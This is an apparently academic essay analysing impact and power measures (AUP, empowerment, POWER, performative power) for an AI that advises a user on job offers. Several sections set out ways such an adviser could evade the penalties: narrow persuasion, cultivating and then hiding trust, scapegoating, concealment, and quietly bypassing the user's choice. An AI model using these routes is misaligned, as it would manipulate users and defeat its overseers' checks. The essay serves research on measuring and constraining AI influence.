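The weight λ determines whether any of these scores changes the adviser's behaviour. Suppose an honest adviser has a primary reward of 1 if the user takes A, and the user is choosing now. Recommending A raises the expected reward by 0.75q and incurs a penalty of λ × 1.5q. More trust increases both in the same proportion, so the adviser speaks if λ is below 0.5 and stays silent if it is above, regardless of how much the user trusts it. A corrupt adviser, whose primary reward comes from D, has the same threshold, so no value of λ silences it and lets the honest one speak.

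Building trust is easier to discourage than using it. If the adviser could first raise q from 0.5 to 0.9, and would then use the trust on a single choice, the gain exceeds the penalty only if λ is below about 0.28. When λ is between about 0.28 and 0.5, the adviser uses whatever trust it has but does not try to earn more. Someone worried about AI systems cultivating dependence might want roughly this behavior, but the penalty equally discourages an adviser that would earn the trust by being right.

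This balance depends on the user making only one choice. Suppose the user changes jobs every year for five years, and the auxiliary goals count how many times they take each option. At q = 0.9, advice on the first choice still has an unscaled penalty of 1.35, but the scale now includes everything the adviser could achieve in the four later years, so the scaled penalty is only 0.085. The designers would need a λ above 7.9 to keep the adviser silent in the first year, but only above 0.5 in the last. Discounting would narrow this gap because the later years would count for less.

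The number of users has no effect on the scaled penalty if the adviser sends everyone the same recommendation, because dividing by the scale cancels it along with the arbitrary units of the rewards. With a million users at q = 0.1, a recommendation changes 75,000 people's jobs. If each auxiliary goal counts the users who take one option, the penalty is 150,000, the scale is 1,000,000 and the scaled penalty is 0.15. The scaled penalty is also 0.15 for an adviser with a single user at q = 0.1.

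Turner and colleagues found a similar threshold in their experiments, where reaching the goal ended the episode. After that, the agent can no longer achieve any auxiliary goal, so the penalty equals the scale and the corrected reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished its task.

### The experiments

The original tests used *gridworlds*, small simulated floor plans in which an agent can move in four directions or wait. Turner and colleagues used five of them. They designed the one with an off-switch themselves and took the other four from earlier research. Each had a side effect that the primary reward did not mention:

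- pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it
- bumping into a person who paces back and forth
- disabling an off-switch
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back
- blocking a pallet on its way to a person

The agent earned 1 point for completing its task. If it caused the side effect, the researchers subtracted 2 points, which the agent could not observe. For each trial, they randomly generated 30 auxiliary reward functions without reference to crates, people or vases. As few as five were enough to produce careful behaviour, which the researchers took as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to achieve others. The version of AUP that learned without a model of the environment disabled the off-switch because of the delayed-effects problem.

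None of these experiments tests advice to a person. Two of the gridworlds include a human figure, but the agent can only collide with one or interrupt a delivery to the other. It can't tell them anything, and they make no choice that depends on it. Turner had tried AUP on seven similar puzzles in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. There he relayed a criticism that such results are like demonstrating a theoretical superintelligence by having it play tic-tac-toe, and answered that they at least supported the basic premises.

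Random auxiliary goals are also less convenient for an adviser than for a robot on a grid. As with POWER, goals defined over the whole state would include some about the wording of the conversation. The four goals in the example avoid this by rewarding only the user's choice, but whoever writes such goals must first know which choices matter.

### General trust and trust in one request

In the comments on Turner's 2018 proposal, a reader questioned whether AUP penalizes winning a person over, using the example of an AI that persuades its operator to run a piece of code. If the AI wins the operator's trust first and then presents the code, AUP should discourage this, because an operator who will run anything helps with almost any goal. But the AI could present the code first and argue only for running that code, which the reader suggested would help with the primary goal and be useless for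 the others.

Turner asked why gaining trust would not also be useful for other goals. The reader replied that the AI had already committed to what the trust was for. Turner doubted that trust worked like this. The reader then conceded that "trust" might usually be general, and that the strategy was perhaps better described as presenting an argument for one particular request.

The four-option example can represent both kinds of influence. General trust raises q from 0.5 to 0.9 for every recommendation and has a scaled penalty of 0.48. Suppose the adviser instead gives an excellent argument for A, so that the user will follow a recommendation of A with probability 0.9 but any other with probability 0.5. Only the value for A rises, by 0.30, and the scaled penalty is 0.12. An adviser whose goal is for the user to take A gets the same benefit from the argument as from general trust, with a quarter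 of the penalty. With 100 options, general trust would raise 100 values, while the argument would still raise one. If the auxiliary set did not include A, the argument would incur no penalty.

A theorem in *Towards a New Impact Measure* limits how far this can go. Turner proves that an agent cannot change its ability to achieve its own goal without changing its ability to achieve at least one other. The proof covers all goals a computer could evaluate, and he acknowledges that no real application can consider so many. A practical penalty uses a sample of these goals, and a narrow argument may affect few of those sampled.

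The experiments on persuasion suggest that both kinds of influence are real. In the study by Jones and colleagues, students became more willing to accept an adviser's next answer after the adviser had been right about unrelated questions, which is general trust. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far an AI could shift people's views on the single policy it was arguing for. The AUP penalty depends on whether this also made people easier to persuade on other policies, which is a separate question.

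Turner's other reply was that taking over the world would surely make the AI's existence more secure, and so make it better able to achieve other goals even if the code itself did not serve them. If the AI found a way around the measurement, a second safeguard called *intent verification* should catch it. Each step of an honest plan should make the primary goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Any step that fails this test gets an extra penalty, on the assumption that it is meant to reduce the measured impact. The reader objected that if intent verification was enough to make an AI safe, it was unclear what AUP added.

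Intent verification, which rejects steps that don't serve the primary goal, would stop some manoeuvres by an adviser. Suppose the adviser won a user's trust, used it, and then deliberately lowered it again to look harmless. The last step would fail the test because it would not help the primary goal. But the test allows narrow persuasion. A persuasive argument for A passes easily when the primary goal is for the user to take A, because the argument serves that goal.

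Two more of the reader's questions bear on advice. The first was about how finely the modeller divides up actions. If gaining and losing trust are separate actions, the unscaled penalties add up to 2.4. If one long conversation counts as a single action and trust ends where it began, the changes cancel and this part of the penalty is zero. Turner agreed that AUP has to measure impact along the whole course of the agent's actions, and thought ordinary actions were fine-grained enough. The reader accepted this remedy but thought the problem suggested a gap in the general argument for safety.

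In the 2018 version, the designers measured impact in units of some tiny reference action, such as making one paperclip, and gave the AI a budget of N units. The reader's second question was what the unit would be for a chatbot, whose actions are strings of text. If the unit is a meaningless string, any meaningful message may exceed the budget. If it is an imitation of what a person would write, the budget would be enormous, because people occasionally write things with enormous consequences. Turner answered that designers should start with a small N and raise it slowly until the system becomes useful. In the four-option example, if the unit is a remark that raises the user's follow rate by 0.01, a recommendation on a present choice uses 45 units at q = 0.9 and 25 units at q = 0.5, so a budget of 30 would let the adviser help only the users who trusted it less.

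In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Stuart Armstrong objects that AUP measures what the agent itself could do from now on, so it may not count influence the agent has placed in something it no longer controls.

### Penalizing the adviser's ability to achieve its own goal

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner suggested using the agent's own primary reward as the only auxiliary goal, so that the agent would try to "gain utility, while also not changing your ability to gain utility". This might resolve the difficulty with narrow influence, although he suggested it for other reasons. He later developed this variant for highly capable systems, where he considered the pursuit of power a greater danger than side effects such as broken vases.

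The table applies both versions to an adviser whose primary goal is for the user to take A. In every row, q starts at 0.5 and the choice comes later.

| What changes | Value for A | Value for each of B, C and D | Scaled penalty with four auxiliary goals | Scaled penalty with the adviser's own goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user trusts all recommendations more (q = 0.9) | +0.30 | +0.30 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
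| The user is more open to A alone | +0.30 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| The user commits to A | +0.375 | −0.625 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Three worthless jobs replace B, C and D | 0 | −0.625 | 0.75 | 0 |

When the auxiliary is the adviser's own goal, general trust and a narrow argument for A have the same penalty, so presenting the request first no longer helps. But in the last row, the adviser has destroyed three of the user's four job offers, and the penalty is zero because the adviser's own prospects are unchanged.

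Critics of the variant made this point with a more dangerous example. An AI whose task is to design new viruses in a laboratory might accidentally cause a pandemic. Reading biology textbooks would make it better at its task, so the penalty would discourage reading them. The pandemic would not affect its ability to design viruses, so it would incur no penalty. The critics also expected the agent either to do nothing or to ignore the penalty, depending on λ, because the reward and the penalty are exact opposites. In the four-option example, an adviser with this penalty recommends A on a present choice if λ is below 0.25 and stays silent if it is above. The ordinary penalty produces an equally abrupt switch at 0.5, so this criticism is not a clear reason to prefer either version here.

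Turner defended the underlying idea with the example of a factory manager whose employer asks for as many paperclips as possible this month but forbids any increase in production capacity. The manager can still plan ahead and deal with problems. Another researcher replied that the instruction is clear only because people already understand what production capacity is, and asked whether it covered repairing a machine, making staff work longer hours, or spreading propaganda that led other people to hand over paperclips. The propaganda example is the most relevant to an adviser, who also influences what people believe. A reputation for good advice is part of an adviser's production capacity, but so is a user's accurate understanding of their own options, and it is hard to give useful advice without improving one or the other. Turner accepted that there were good arguments against his equations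 but still thought a better version might exist.

### What the modeller has to know

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* lists three limitations of AUP: it has no method for choosing λ, it gives no guarantee about violations, and it requires designers to compute the agent's optimal value for every auxiliary goal. A computer can learn these values by trial and error on a small grid, but for an adviser they depend on the whole response model. Each figure in this section assumes somebody already knows what the user would do after silence, when the next choice will come, and the value of q.

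The method that William Overman and Mohsen Bayati propose there avoids the computation. It keeps the shape of the AUP penalty but replaces the attainable values with scores from a group of overseers, which might be smaller AI models or simple rules. The penalty is the total amount by which their scores for an action differ from their scores for a cautious baseline, such as deferring to a person. The weight then adjusts itself as the system runs:

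λ (next) = λ (now) + η × (loss − α)

The loss measures how bad the latest outcome was, from 0 to 1. α is the average loss the designers will tolerate, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless step lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless steps to undo one harmful step. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss eventually falls to α or below if a sufficiently cautious setting prevents harm.

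In their tests, weaker overseers restrained a stronger model that was trying to cause harm in software-editing tasks, and the method reduced unethical choices in text-based adventure games. In both settings, the violation rate came close to the target.

Two of the method's assumptions may not hold for an adviser. The method assumes that the system observes the loss, but a user may take years to discover that a job was a bad choice. It also assumes that the cautious baseline is safe enough, but staying silent is not safe enough when the user is about to accept a fraudulent offer. Since the overseers can score anything, the penalty no longer measures what the adviser could achieve. If no overseer scores how much the user has come to rely on the adviser, the adviser can raise q from 0.5 to 0.9 without any penalty.

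## Whether the scores can tell advice from direct control

An AI has mediated influence when it affects the world through a person's choice, as an adviser does. It has direct control when it can act without that choice, as a program does when it accepts a job offer on its owner's behalf. Empowerment, POWER and AUP all respond to an adviser's influence. If they responded differently to direct control of the same strength, designers could use them to permit advice and restrict direct control.

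### Power over a person and the right to decide

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes *power-to*, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from *power-over*, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. One person can gain power-to without anybody losing it. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer becomes richer, and other people become healthier. Bales argues that the common prediction that AI systems will seek power is about power-to, because it rests on what helps an agent pursue many different goals.

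The three measures are also about power-to, but power-to and power over others can coincide. Bales points out that control over human labour can itself be a form of power-to. The adviser is an extreme case because it can act only through its power over the user.

Having power over somebody does not always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. He reserves *domination* for illegitimate power over others. He thinks legitimacy plausibly depends on whether the holder could use the power against people's interests or without regard to them. The formulas contain no term for consent or legitimacy.

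In economics, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) draws a related distinction between *formal authority*, the right to decide, and *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board of directors but often little control over it. In the paper's model, a subordinate proposes one of several projects that look alike at first. With probability E, the superior learns what each project is worth to her and picks her favourite. Otherwise she approves any proposal from an informed subordinate, because a blind pick might be much worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

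The model offers a possible explanation for the follow rate, q. Suppose the user is the superior, the adviser always knows which option it wants, and the user's favourite is equally likely to be any of the four options. The user follows the adviser whenever they are uninformed, so q equals 1 − E. A user who looks into one decision in ten (E = 0.1) has a follow rate of 0.9. Aghion and Tirole show that overload, urgent deadlines and a superior's reputation for not interfering in minor matters can all increase a subordinate's real authority. Any of these could raise q while the user keeps the right to decide.

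In an older definition by Herbert Simon, quoted in a footnote to the same paper, a worker accepts a boss's orders only within an "area of acceptance". The worker is like the checker with k acceptable options, except that the checker receives advice instead of orders.

A person can keep the right to decide without exercising judgement. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites research in which algorithmic decision support led to overreliance and diminished judgement among people who still had formal authority. A response model records how often the user overrules the adviser, but not whether they have the right to, so it is the same for a user who could overrule the adviser but never does as for one who can't.

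### The identical-model argument

Suppose that a machine replaces the user. The AI sends it a command naming one of the four offers, and the machine accepts that offer with probability 0.925. Because of a fault, it accepts each of the others with probability 0.025. If it receives no command, it picks at random. We can then argue as follows:

1. Each measure depends only on the environment model, the AI's available actions and settings that the modeller chooses, such as the discount factor and the reward functions.
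2. The environment model represents the user only through transition probabilities.
3. The machine has the same transition probabilities as the user at q = 0.9.
4. Therefore, with the same settings, each measure gives the AI the same score in both cases.

The scores are the same whether the AI advises the user or controls the machine directly. In both cases, empowerment is 1.50 bits, POWER is 0.77, the scaled AUP penalty for acting on a present choice is 1.35, and the option count is 4. Effective empowerment also depends on how the AI actually behaves, but it is also the same if the AI's commands to the machine match its recommendations to the user.

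The first premise follows from the definitions. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel P(x | r), so two identical tables have the same capacity. POWER and AUP depend on optimal values, which depend only on the rewards, the discount factor and the transition probabilities, whatever the states represent.

Oberman reaches a similar conclusion. In his model, a message can change the probabilities of what happens next by at most the probability that the person obeys it. He measures this change as *total variation distance*, the largest difference that the message makes to the probability of any event. An adviser with a compliance rate of 0.9 can shift probabilities by up to 0.9. In the four-option example the distance is only 0.675, because a user who picks at random sometimes takes the recommended option anyway. Both distances would be the same for a machine with the same probabilities.

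### What a more detailed model changes

Including a real user's beliefs, memories and choices in the model can change the scores, but advice and direct control can still score the same. Suppose the user always remembers what the adviser recommended, even when they do something else. If the state includes this memory, the adviser has 2 bits of empowerment instead of 1.50. An AI that controls a machine also has 2 bits if the machine logs each command. However detailed the model of the user, we can imagine a machine with the same number of internal states and the same probabilities of moving between them. The calculation gives the same result for both, whether or not we call one of those states a belief.

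Users can also withdraw their trust. If the user stops listening after one disliked recommendation, the adviser's POWER over a series of choices falls below 0.77, because the adviser can no longer get a disliked option every time. With a machine that carries out every command, POWER would stay at 0.77. The user's ability to object therefore lowers the score, but a safety fuse that disconnected the controls after one forbidden command and left the machine to pick at random would lower it too.

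A checker's refusals have a similar effect. If the checker accepts only A and B, the adviser has 1 bit of empowerment instead of 2. An AI operating a machine also has 1 bit if the buttons for C and D both select A. A modeller cannot tell from the score alone whether the missing bit is due to someone's good judgement or to faulty buttons.

The second premise does not hold for every version of the measures. In Stavrianos's multi-player version of POWER, the user is a separate player with their own rewards and score. But the adviser's score still depends only on what the user does, so replacing the user with a machine that acts the same way would not change that score.

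The user and the machine do differ in how they would respond to a change in the world. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In its simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares, with cheese in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. If an experimenter reverses these odds and the mouse has a chance to learn about it, it will go left instead of right. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe became wider, so it is not an agent.

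To apply this test to the job offers, suppose D turns out to be a fraud, and both the user and the machine receive this information. Whenever the user would have taken D, they now pick at random among the other three. The adviser's empowerment falls from 1.50 to 1.16 bits. The machine still accepts D on command, so the AI's empowerment over it stays at 1.50 bits.

The test requires at least two environment models, one from before the change and one from after. The result also depends on where the modeller draws the boundary of the system. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat connected to a heater altered to cool the room. The thermostat would not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the alteration. They therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. Likewise, the job-accepting machine fails the test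 on its own but may pass it together with an engineer who disables the button for D. Kenton and colleagues also remark that people may be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and "manipulable like tools in others". A user who ignored the news about D would fail the test just as the machine does.

The identical-model argument therefore still holds in a limited form despite these objections. Advice and direct control often receive different scores, because people refuse, forget and withdraw trust where machines usually don't. But the scores differ only in size, and no score shows whether the influence comes through advice or direct control.

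People who want to distinguish advice from direct control can add that information by hand. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades an agent's causal impact on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0 for an agent that can only observe. It also describes systems whose outputs affect physical reality only after a person has interpreted them, made a decision or acted. The person who classifies the system has to know how its outputs reach the world.

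### Adding the user's choice to the calculation

A modeller can also make the route part of the calculation by naming the user's choice as a separate variable. Let M be the AI's action, H the user's choice and S the outcome. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(M; H, S) = I(M; H) + I(M; S | H)

The left-hand side is how much the user's choice and the outcome together reveal about the AI's action. The first term on the right is how much the choice alone reveals, and the second is how much more the outcome reveals once the choice is known. If the AI can affect the outcome only by changing the user's choice, the second term is zero. A positive value means that some influence bypasses the choice, provided that no hidden factor affects both the AI's action and the outcome.

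Suppose that an adviser with q = 0.9 also fills in the acceptance form, and can set the starting date to January or June without asking. If it picks the recommendation and the date independently, with equal chances for each possibility, then:

- the user's choice of job reveals 1.50 bits about the AI's action
- the starting date reveals another 1 bit to someone who knows which job the user chose
- the total is 2.50 bits

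Ordinary empowerment gives only the total, so an AI that controlled 2.50 bits entirely through advice would have the same score, even though its second term would be zero.

The choice of M's distribution matters here, as it does for empowerment. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) describe mutual information as factual influence and channel capacity as potential influence in *Quantifying causal influences*. If the AI always wrote January on the form, the observed bypass would be zero, even though the AI could have written June. A modeller who wants to measure power has to consider both dates.

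### Bypasses that trust conceals

The formula works in the starting-date example because the date is independent of the advice. It can fail if the AI recommends a job and then accepts that job itself. Janzing and colleagues show that conditional mutual information can be zero despite a strong direct influence, because one variable may copy another.

An AI could recommend an offer, ask for the user's decision, and then accept the recommended offer whatever the user answers, bypassing the user's choice completely. The table gives the values when the AI picks each of the four offers a quarter of the time.

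| Follow rate q | Bits shown by the user's choice | Bypass according to the formula (bits) | Bypass if an experimenter sets the user's choice (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.55 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2 |

The more the user trusts the AI, the less of the bypass appears in the third column. At q = 1, the user's choice already reveals what the AI did, so the outcome adds no information. An observer would see a user choosing jobs and getting them, and could not tell that the answers had no effect.

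An experiment can expose the bypass. If the experimenter makes the user answer B while the AI accepts whatever it recommended, the outcome still follows the AI. The last column uses *information flow*, an existing measure that replaces observed choices with choices set by intervention. Information flow past the user's choice is 2 bits at every follow rate here, but it would be zero if the AI only advised and the user decided.

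The drawback is that the parts no longer add up to the total. At q = 0.9, *information flow* is 1.50 bits from the AI to the user's choice and 2 bits from the AI directly to the outcome, although the AI's action contains only 2 bits. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) notes more generally that one cannot expect such a measure to obey a chain rule. It adds that an intervention disturbs the system, so it is unclear how well the result describes the undisturbed system. The disturbance could be considerable when the AI is an adviser, because a user who has to give a prescribed answer is no longer choosing.

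### Which variable is the choice

Even with an intervention, somebody has to decide what H stands for. An experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) shows how much can depend on this choice. In one condition, participants who wanted to cancel something received an AI-written letter that requested a suspension instead. Of the 60 participants, 45 sent the AI's version, seven sent a letter that carried out the cancellation, and eight sent nothing. So about 87% sent a letter, compared with 88% when the AI complied with the request.

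Suppose half of users had the AI that switched the letters, half had the compliant one, and every letter sent with the compliant AI was a genuine cancellation. Knowing whether a user sent a cancellation, a suspension or nothing would then provide about 0.62 bits of information about which AI they had. All of that information bypasses the user's choice if H is the decision to cancel, which was the same for everyone, but passes through it if H is the act of sending a particular letter. Which definition of H to use depends on whether we think a person who sends a letter has chosen everything in it, and the numbers can't settle that.

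Other decisions involve more than one person's choice. If a judge sentences a defendant on an AI's advice, the AI's influence passes through the judge's decision but not through any decision by the defendant. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* argues that, besides considering the judge, we should ask whether the person subject to the decision has room to understand, question and reshape it. Treating the judge's ruling as H would classify the AI as an adviser even if the defendant had no say.

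Oberman leaves out another kind of influence that complicates the choice of H. In his model, a person either obeys a message or acts on a default policy that the message does not affect. He notes that if the person responded to what the message says, it would also influence what they do when they are not obeying it. A persuasive argument might work this way, by changing what the user would decide independently. A modeller who defined H as following or ignoring a recommendation would miss this influence.

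### When approval makes the user a wire

The decomposition can also measure how much the user contributes. With q = 0.9 and every recommendation equally likely, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about which job the user ends up with. The recommendation accounts for 1.50 bits, and the user's departures from it account for the other 0.50. At q = 1, the recommendation accounts for all 2 bits.

Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, examine a similar case, in which a binary message passes from X to Z to Y, and Z and Y each occasionally flip it. Their measure compares the outcome after a specific event with the outcome expected without it. If Z almost always passes the message on unchanged, its measured effect on Y is close to zero when it does so, and they suggest that X has started a chain reaction. If Z unexpectedly flips the message, its effect is very large,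 as though acting of its own volition. They do not claim this is the only correct way to assign responsibility.

In the four-option example, the same measure assigns the user 0.11 bits for following a recommendation at q = 0.9 and 5.32 bits for taking a particular option that the adviser did not recommend. Weighted by probability, these average to the 0.50 bits above. As q approaches 1, the score for following approaches zero.

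A user who approves every recommendation is therefore formally equivalent to a wire. This seems right for someone who clicks "accept" without reading, but wrong for a checker who examines four good offers, finds them all acceptable and is happy to let the adviser pick. Both users have the same response model and contribute zero bits. The test from Kenton and colleagues could separate them, because the checker would refuse an offer after learning that it was a fraud. But the modeller would have to make one of the offers bad, or at least know how each user would respond if it were.

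### Removing the incentive to act through a person

Researchers have also used causal paths to change what an AI tries to do. The idea comes from a method for separating the ways a cause can produce an effect. In an example from Schamberg and colleagues, a contraceptive pill may directly increase the risk of thrombosis but also reduce it by preventing pregnancy, which is a risk factor. Pearl (2001), in a paper also called *Direct and Indirect Effects*, showed how to define the effect along some of these paths without holding the variables on the other paths fixed. To find the pill's direct effect, we ask what would happen if a woman took it but her chance of pregnancy stayed what it would have been without the pill.

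Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use this idea to protect what they call *delicate* parts of the world, which are easy to manipulate and hard to specify a good reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. The AI evaluates each action as if the delicate part would develop the way it would have after some default action, so the AI gains nothing by changing that part.

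In their illustration, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate, the agent calculates as if the person will still be on the path, so it takes the long way and collects 1. It doesn't try to change the person's position, but it still responds to it, taking the short path if the person falls into the river for some other reason.

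For the adviser, the result depends on what the designers treat as delicate. Suppose its goal is for the user to take A. If the user's choice is delicate, the adviser has to evaluate every recommendation as if the user had a 0.25 chance of taking A, the same as after silence. All four recommendations are then equally good, so the adviser has no reason to give useful advice. If trust is delicate instead, the adviser still has a reason to recommend A, because with q at 0.5 it expects a 0.625 chance of success. But it gains nothing from flattery that would raise q to 0.9, because it calculates as if q would stay at 0.5.

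In a simulated recommendation system, Farquhar and colleagues instead treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought a service may earn loyalty by being good. They call such decisions ethically complicated. Loyalty resembles trust in an adviser, so a designer who followed their reasoning would let an adviser try to earn trust.

The simulation also showed that users' preferences can change even when the system has no incentive to change them. Users became more interested in whatever topics the system showed them, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but did not stop it. An adviser with no incentive to gain trust may likewise gain it by giving good advice.

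The method has practical limits too. Designers must draw a causal graph, which is difficult when it is unclear how to divide the world into variables. They must also be able to observe the delicate variables at least partly, and beliefs are hard to observe. Farquhar and colleagues add that designers generally cannot use experiments to identify path-specific effects over more than one step, so they have to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

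Kenton and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about reading incentives from a graph. They discuss an earlier proposal to reward a recommendation system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. The graph of this proposal seems to show that the system has no incentive to influence the user's opinions. But if engineers trained the model on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions, and so the system's behaviour. The same graph can therefore describe both a system that adapts to how it influences people and one that does not. Kenton and colleagues propose a more detailed graph that also shows how each relationship came about.

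Another of their examples includes an agent that closely resembles the trusting user. In a common design for learning systems, a *critic* estimates how good each action is, and an *actor* follows the critic by choosing the action it rates highest. If a modeller treats the actor as part of the environment, a standard analysis can wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world. Treating the actor and the critic as two agents avoids this error. Treating the user as part of the environment is therefore harmless when calculating how much an adviser can do, but it can mislead a modeller about what the adviser has an incentive to do.

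### Holding an AI responsible for what people do

Knowing whether an AI acted through advice or direct control would not settle how a penalty should treat the resulting effects. *Towards a New Impact Measure* cites a dilemma that Turner had set out earlier in 2018. If a penalty for an AI's effects on the world also counts effects that other people produce, the AI has a reason to restrain those people, which Turner calls *clinginess*. If the penalty excludes those effects, the AI has a reason to get people to cause them on its behalf, which he calls *scapegoating*.

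Both problems can arise with advice. An adviser penalized for any change of job would be clingy, discouraging a user who had independently decided to leave. If the penalty excused people's own decisions, the adviser could steer the user into a fraudulent job without being penalized.

Turner proposed AUP partly to avoid both scapegoating and clinginess. He wrote, "Clearly, AUP has no scapegoating incentive", and explained that the penalty depends on changes in what the AI could achieve, not on who is to blame, so AUP penalizes building a powerful successor about as much as becoming one. He argued that AUP also avoids clinginess, because it compares each action with doing nothing from the present moment and does not penalize the state of the world itself.

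The first claim holds up well for advice, and the identical-model argument explains why. When the user is choosing now and would otherwise pick at random, recommending A raises its probability by 0.75q, with a scaled penalty of 1.5q. If the AI accepts A itself, the probability rises by 0.75 and the penalty is 1.5. The penalty is twice the change in probability either way, so acting through a person doesn't lower the AI's penalty for the same change in probability.

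The claim about clinginess holds only partly. If a user decides to take a job without prompting, AUP includes that decision in the comparison with silence, so the adviser has no reason to interfere. But people's reactions to what the adviser says do count toward the penalty. Suppose q is 0.9, the user will choose later, and the adviser truthfully warns them that D is a fraud. Whenever the user would have taken D, they will now pick from the other three instead. The adviser can no longer get them to take D, and its scaled penalty for the warning is 0.26. A warning so vague that the user ignored it would have no penalty.

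Turner recognised this kind of problem and listed clinginess and concealment among the ways to game the penalty. Both reduce the impact of people's reactions to the AI's plans. He hoped that intent verification would prevent them by rejecting actions that do not serve the AI's primary goal. That might stop an adviser from actively hiding the fraud, but not from staying silent, because doing nothing always passes the check.

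AUP can even favour direct control over advice when the AI can use either. Suppose an AI whose goal is for the user to take A can either recommend it at q = 0.9 or accept it on the user's behalf. With λ at 0.25, the gain after the penalty is 0.34 for recommending A and 0.375 for accepting it directly. Accepting directly scores higher whenever λ is low enough for the AI to act at all, because the reward and the penalty both grow in proportion to the AI's control. To make the AI ask first, designers would have to add a penalty for acting without the user, but the AI could avoid that penalty by talking the user into doing the same thing.

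## Measures designed for influence over people and for the power people keep

Empowerment, POWER and AUP treat the user as part of the AI's environment. Other measures represent people explicitly. Some of these measure how much a system can change what people do, and others measure how much people can still achieve for themselves.

### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, wanted to describe the power of digital platforms without first having to define the markets they compete in. They define a firm's *performative power* as

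P = max over f of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the set of people who use the service. For each person u, z(u) describes what they do now, and z_f(u) describes what they would do if the firm took action f, such as changing its recommendation algorithm. The modeller chooses dist, which measures how much z(u) and z_f(u) differ. Performative power is the largest average change in people's behaviour that the firm could cause with a single action.

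In the four-option example, let z be the job the user takes, and let the distance be 1 if the job changes and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the adviser has been silent and now recommends A to everyone. A share q of users follow, and three quarters of those would otherwise have taken a different job, so performative power is 0.75q, or 0.675 at q = 0.9. If the adviser knows which job each user would have picked, it can recommend a different one, which raises performative power to 0.9. Similarly, Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm in their market model has the most performative power when it can tailor its decisions to each person.

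Under this measure, power rises in direct proportion to trust, as it does under POWER, and the score is easier to interpret than bits when there are many users. For the broadcast to a million users at q = 0.1, the score is 0.075, which corresponds to the 75,000 changed jobs. The distance can also reflect the stakes, for example by counting a move to a fraudulent employer as ten times as large as a move between two good ones. Hardt and colleagues caution that power and harm are different concepts, and that inferring one from the other takes further argument.

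The formula scores only the adviser's most effective action, so it doesn't measure how many outcomes the adviser can choose between. If a checker takes A by default but would also accept B, the adviser scores 1, because recommending B always changes the checker's choice. The score is still 1 if the checker would accept any of the four jobs, although the adviser's empowerment doubles from 1 bit to 2.

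Performative power distinguishes advice from direct control only if the modeller chooses a suitable z. If z is the job each user ends up with, an AI that accepts job A on everyone's behalf changes three quarters of the jobs and scores 0.75, the same as a fully trusted adviser. If z is the job each user says they want when asked, the adviser still scores 0.75, but the AI that ignores those answers scores 0.

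### Measuring it on a search engine

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison shopping service in search results. The case depended partly on how much traffic a search engine can redirect by rearranging its results. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this in *An engine not a camera*, using a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results page each time one of 85 participants searched. Over five months it recorded about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google.

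In the normal order, people clicked on the top result 43% of the time. When the extension swapped it with the second result, they clicked on it 24% of the time, a 44% drop. It lost more than half its clicks when it was moved down two places. For searches that normally showed a shopping box, a one-place drop combined with ads and boxes reduced clicks on the top result by 66%. In every arrangement, whatever came first received the most clicks on average.

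The drop of 19 percentage points is a lower bound on performative power, because the extension made only mild changes. It doesn't measure trust, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues list as one possible cause, alongside layout and people's limited ability to process a lot of information. The extension also only hid or reordered content that the search engine had already selected, so the experiment didn't test what people would do with a worthless result in first place. The studies of helpful chatbots have the same gap.

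### A second adviser

Hardt and colleagues study competition in a model where a firm sets a rule and people change their behaviour to satisfy it. For example, a video platform decides which videos to promote, and creators adapt their videos to be promoted. A creator will spend no more on adapting than promotion is worth to them beyond their best alternative elsewhere. If promotion is worth 10 and the alternative is worth 7, they will spend at most 3. Hardt and colleagues prove that

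P ≤ 2LΔγ

Δγ is this surplus, and L is the most a creator can change their behaviour per unit of cost. The factor of 2 appears because a creator may already have moved as far as the surplus allows in one direction and could move equally far in the other. A monopoly can therefore have considerable performative power, but only if it offers people something better than their outside options.

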